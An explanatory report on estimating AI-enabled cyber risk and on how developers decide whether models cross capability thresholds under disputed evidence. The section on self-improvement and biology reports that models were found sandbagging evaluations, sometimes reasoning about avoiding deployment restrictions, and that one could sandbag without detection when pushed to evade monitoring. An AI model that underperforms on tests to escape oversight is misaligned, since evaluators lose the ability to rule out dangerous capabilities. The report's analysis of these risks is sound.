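*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, assesses the methods behind 27 existing estimates. It notes that security companies have a commercial incentive to publish large figures. Its own estimate, built from three sources, is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

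| Component | Yearly cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' direct losses | About $200bn | A US academic survey, scaled to the world |
| Businesses' losses and response costs | About $200bn | A UK government survey, scaled to the world |
| Additional spending on defence | About $100bn | Global cybersecurity spending |

Surveys of victims avoid some of the bias in reported crime, but scaling two countries' results to the whole world by economic output assumes that losses are a similar share of output elsewhere. GovAI excludes stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation because they are hard to measure, but includes spending on prevention, which some would regard as a response to cybercrime rather than a loss from it.

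These choices affect how dangerous an AI model looks. Some AI companies' thresholds imply concern at about $100 billion of added damage. Under GovAI's central estimate, AI would have to increase cybercrime by 20% to cause that much damage. The required increase is 100% at the lower end of the interval and 10% at the upper end. Leaving out defence spending raises the central figure from 20% to 25%.

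It is also unclear what "without AI" means, because attackers already use AI. Murray and colleagues mostly rely on data from the two or three years before their study, when they believe AI gave attackers little help. Their baseline assumes that any AI available to attackers could not solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. In support, they note that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. But that is five of 40 tasks, probably including some of the easiest, so the assumption holds only if attackers made little use of such models. If AI was already increasing losses during those years, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low.

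More data will not easily settle the dispute. Estimating a success rate requires data on both successful and failed attacks, but victims often hide attacks and attackers rarely reveal their failures. GovAI concludes that even a 20% increase caused by AI would not be directly detectable in the available damage figures. AI also helps defenders and could reduce the total cost of cybercrime, in which case the totals would not show attackers' uplift.

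### Rare, large losses

Average yearly losses are a poor guide to rare, very damaging events. Suppose a computer worm (a program that spreads between machines by itself) has a 5% chance of occurring each year and causes $20 billion of damage on average. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, although most years would have no loss and a year with a worm would average $20 billion. If AI triples the probability to 15%, the expected loss rises to $3 billion a year.

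The average also depends on the worst cases, for which there is little evidence. If one worm in ten causes $200 billion of damage and the others cause $20 billion each, the average damage is $38 billion and the expected loss with AI is $5.7 billion. A record of ten past worms would have a 35% chance of including none of the $200 billion worms, so an analyst who relied on that record could easily underestimate the loss by almost half.

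The nine cyber models handle extreme losses poorly because Murray and colleagues asked experts for a range around the average damage, not for the probability of such losses. They acknowledge that this probably understates total risk where a few attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models the risk from worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which both spread around the world in 2017. It splits this risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to release a worm and the resulting damage. GovAI combined historical cases with a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. It asked them what would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to overcome the main technical obstacle to such worms.

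GovAI asked respondents for the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, as well as for expected damage. With the AI capability, their median estimate of that probability roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The two increases can differ because expected damage also depends on smaller worms and on how far damage from the largest worms exceeds $10 billion.

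GovAI concludes that the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. This is more cautious than the survey's medians, since a doubling to $20 billion, for example, would add $10 billion. The caution is sensible because the sample was small and the historical evidence is fragmentary. The estimate assumes the capability is widely available, so it is not a forecast for any existing AI model. The respondents disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

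### The case for numbers and the objection of false precision

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers let people compare AI with other risks and set enforceable limits. US aviation rules, for instance, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying. Numbers also make disagreements easier to find, since two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that their estimates of the number of attackers differ tenfold.

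One could reply that aviation's risk estimates draw on a long record of flights and component failures, while those for AI rest mainly on judgement. A limit on expected damage from AI might therefore look as rigorous as the aviation rule but be much harder to check. Risk estimates also cannot determine how much risk to accept.

Murray and colleagues also argue for quantitative estimates because they can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and actual damage hardly changes, the model needs revising. Given GovAI's finding, this test would work only for large effects, since a 20% increase would be undetectable. Even the cause of a large change would be hard to identify, because AI capabilities and attackers' behaviour are changing at the same time. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before cyber uplift trials, which would test individual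 factors more cleanly.

A single figure such as $79.2 million can suggest false precision, because it looks like a measurement but is calculated from guesses. An interval, such as $19 million to $326 million, makes the uncertainty visible. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers from their nine cyber models for decisions. But someone who decides without numbers that an AI model adds little risk has also made assumptions about attackers, success rates and damage, and these are harder to challenge if they stay unstated.

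That defence works only if the interval includes the important uncertainties. The invented model, like the nine real ones, assumes that every attacker can use the AI without restriction. If safeguards prevented 70% of the uplift, the median loss would be about $38 million, less than half the original figure. Simulation would not reveal this, because the model contains no factor for safeguards. Saltelli and colleagues also warn that modellers may choose narrow ranges to make a result look useful.

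One compromise is to report broad bands. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that places likelihood and severity in bands spanning orders of magnitude. In the invented case, "tens to hundreds of millions of dollars" gives most of the information in the 90% interval. But a band can hide an important change, such as the rise from $20 million to $79 million.

Comparisons within a risk model are often more reliable than its totals. If the baseline in the invented case is ten times too high, correcting it lowers the median loss to $7.9 million, but the chance of success is still the factor most in need of better evidence. But this ranking depends on the range assumed for each factor. Raising the log standard deviation of damage from 0.5 to 0.7 makes damage the largest source of uncertainty, at 50% of the log-variance, and reduces the share from the chance of success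 to 37%.

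## Decisions at capability thresholds when results are disputed

A developer has to decide whether to add safeguards before releasing a model, even though a risk estimate can range from $19 million to $326 million. AI companies make this decision using capability thresholds, the levels at which they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold and a more severe "Critical" threshold for dangers such as cyberattacks. Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, and in those cases the decision depends on what the developer has to prove.

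### Two burdens of proof

Suppose the threshold is 50 points on an invented test. The developer could add safeguards only after showing that a model is above 50, or add them unless it has ruled this out. The table applies both rules to four models.

| Score | 95% confidence interval | Safeguards only on proof of crossing | Safeguards unless ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 to 46 | No | No |
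| 47 | 41 to 53 | No | Yes |
| 53 | 47 to 59 | No | Yes |
| 60 | 54 to 66 | Yes | Yes |

The rules agree on the weakest and strongest models but give opposite answers for the two in the middle, on the same evidence.

Developers also have less incentive to test well if they need safeguards only when a crossing is proven, because weak testing can save them the cost of safeguards. With a quarter as many tasks, the intervals would be twice as wide. The model that scored 60 would have an interval from 48 to 72, so its developer could release it without safeguards. If developers instead had to rule out a crossing, weak testing could cost them money, because the model that scored 40 would have an interval from 28 to 52 and would now need safeguards.

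### OpenAI's cyber decisions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the company's first launch of a model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently.

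OpenAI uses one benchmark for each of three skills, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's threshold on all of them. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level security puzzles and scored 90%, up from 87%, on CVE-Bench, a test of flaws in web applications. In Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attacks, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8.

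OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. The simulated networks, for example, lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. Passing the tests therefore didn't prove that the model was High, but OpenAI could no longer use a failed test to rule High out, as it had for earlier models.

Some of the evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached the High threshold. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. On Irregular's three other groups of challenges, it did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High. However, the older model ran in a different harness. A developer that required proof that a model had crossed the threshold could have cited these results and released GPT-5.3-Codex with ordinary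 safeguards.

OpenAI's scoring also makes it harder to rule a capability out. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if any of its 16 attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of passing. In the biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, because a model that refuses may still know the answer.

Public statements blurred the difference between the two burdens of proof. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", but OpenAI wrote in its own post that it lacked "definitive evidence".

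OpenAI faced the same question about the Critical level in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it finds unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and develops working exploits for them.
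- Given only a high-level goal, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI based its August decision on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests, without waiting for more evidence. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

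On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because Astra might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In tests led by experts, Astra escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

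These results are strong evidence of ability, and they fit the first condition better than the second because they concern exploits rather than whole campaigns. But the first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the examples cover V8, a browser and an operating system, so even a finding that a model has crossed a threshold can require extrapolation.

OpenAI had been strengthening its controls since August, so the new label changed less than it otherwise would have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards even when Astra was used internally. If OpenAI had waited for proof, its staff could have used the model for weeks with weaker controls.

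### Self-improvement and biology

In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also concluded that the model was below High for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it performs as well as a strong mid-career research engineer. GPT-5.3-Codex was about as good as GPT-5.2-Codex at reproducing real changes to OpenAI's code, and slightly worse at diagnosing 20 past research problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day.

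In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI found, in a passage thezvi quotes, that Astra "meets" the High level for self-improvement and Sol doesn't. Saying that Astra meets the level is a stronger claim than saying that OpenAI couldn't rule it out. OpenAI gave the models five tests: finding out why research experiments had failed, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an already trained model on a fixed budget, and competing on machine-learning problems.

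thezvi considers these tests too few for a good picture, but adequate in combination with experience from internal use. The two models were very close on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although several other tests separated them clearly. A threshold puts models in different categories even when the difference between them is small on some measures.

Results in biology can conflict because of the baseline. GPT-5.3-Codex and other OpenAI models all fell below the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates (42%) when correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but they all beat the median expert (22.1%) on virology questions with images. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology.

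Evaluators disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra too. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. The disagreement did not affect the rating, because OpenAI already treated its models as High in biology. It could matter for the Critical level, which OpenAI has begun preparing to cross.

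thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra noticed it was being tested and held back. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, makes it harder to rule out a capability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, it reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag without detection. A high score is still good evidence of ability, but a low score becomes weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

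Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A negative finding like this deserves more confidence if tests ruled the ability out than if they only failed to demonstrate it. Evaluators cannot safely test the ability by having a model help build a new weapon, so they have to infer it from narrower tasks.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

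Anthropic's warning threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, the estimate neither proves nor rules out that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

The case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold starts with METR's estimate and Anthropic's own unpublished one, both of which are close to two. A confidence interval isn't strictly a range of probabilities, but if METR's is read that way, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is roughly 40%, which is much too high to rule out a crossing.

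The case against is that the best estimate, 1.9, is below two and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR roughly guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and counting only that share lowers the estimate from 1.9 to about 1.7.

The case for treating the threshold as crossed is stronger than the case for waiting for proof, because the threshold is meant as a warning, and a warning delayed until there is proof may come too late. The case for waiting would be better if crossing the threshold required Anthropic to stop training.

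Kwa estimates that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, but this doesn't settle the question, because output per researcher is different from the pace of progress. The estimate has also had little review. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

In an earlier dispute, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its position on the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR also thought the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

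METR's criticism didn't show that Anthropic had crossed a threshold, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. But if a developer has to show that it hasn't crossed one, an inadequate argument is reason enough to require safeguards.

### Disagreements that change the decision

Suppose safeguards cost 20 and would prevent a harm that costs 100. If the probability of the harm without them is *p*, the average saving from adding them is

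100*p* − 20

The safeguards pay for themselves once *p* exceeds 20%. The table shows three disagreements between two analysts.

| First analyst | Second analyst | Average savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | +10 and +50 | Both add safeguards |
| 15% | 25% | −5 and +5 | They disagree |
| 2% | 12% | −18 and −8 | Both do without |

The largest disagreement, 40 percentage points, doesn't change the decision, but a disagreement of 10 points does, because its two estimates lie on either side of 20%. An analyst who thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely can use their average, 25%. That is above 20%, so the safeguards are worth adding.

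Analysts can also disagree about the costs or the safeguards' effectiveness, which changes the break-even probability. If the harm costs 400, safeguards are worthwhile above a probability of 5%. If the harm costs 100 but the safeguards prevent only half of it, they are worthwhile above 40%. Two analysts can disagree about both the probability and the size of the harm and still make the same choice. One might expect a harm of 100 with a probability of 30%, and the other a harm of 300 with a probability of 10%. Both expect an average loss of 30, which is more than the safeguards cost.

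The probability of harm also differs from the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. Suppose only a model above the threshold can cause the harm, and such a model does so 30% of the time. A 40% chance that the model has crossed the threshold then means a 12% chance of harm, which is too low to justify the safeguards. They would be justified if a model above the threshold caused the harm more than half the time.

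A burden of proof implies a view about how the drawbacks of safeguards compare with the harm they are meant to prevent. Suppose harm is certain once a model crosses the threshold. Waiting until a crossing is 95% likely then makes sense only if the drawbacks are 95% as bad as the harm. Adding safeguards unless the chance of a crossing is below 5% makes sense if the drawbacks are 5% as bad. OpenAI's approach to cyber risk is therefore reasonable if it expects severe attacks to do far more damage than the safeguards. OpenAI does expect the safeguards for Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

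A developer can also gather more evidence before it decides. Suppose safeguards cost 20 and the probability of harm is 25%. With perfect foresight, the developer would add safeguards only a quarter of the time, at an average cost of 5, so the information would be worth up to 15. At a probability of 70%, it would be worth only 6, because the developer would usually need the safeguards anyway. These values assume that no harm occurs while the developer waits. OpenAI reduced that risk in August by restricting work with Astra while it continued testing.

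### Who checks the evidence

The people who pay for safeguards are often not the people who would suffer the harm. If a developer pays the full 20 but would bear only a quarter of the harm, its own break-even probability is 80%. When the probability is between 20% and 80%, the developer is better off without the safeguards and society is better off with them. More accurate tests would not remove this conflict, because it exists even when everyone agrees on the probability.

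OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership review the evidence on thresholds. Touzet and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Under this arrangement, the company that pays for the safeguards would not choose the limit, but the auditors would still need access to its evidence.

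Outside reviewers currently depend on developers for access to models. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR this access, along with tokens to run the models. A company that disliked a review could cooperate less the next time.

Developers also withhold evidence from the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey. METR saw some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether leaving it out of the report was appropriate. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, partly because the details could help attackers. That is a good reason, but without the details readers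 cannot check whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Readers can still consider whether a claim serves the company's interests. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra led to delays and restrictions, which makes the rating more credible, although it also advertises a powerful product. A company that says its model has not reached a threshold avoids such delays and restrictions, so its evidence needs closer checking.

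Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer announces that it hasn't but doesn't publish the evidence. If developers make this announcement 95% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the reader's estimate should fall only to 21%. An independent reviewer then examines the evidence and agrees with the developer. If reviewers confirm 95% of true announcements and 10% of false ones, the estimate falls to about 3%. But if the developer chooses what the reviewer sees, and reviewers therefore confirm half of the false announcements, the estimate falls only to about 12%.
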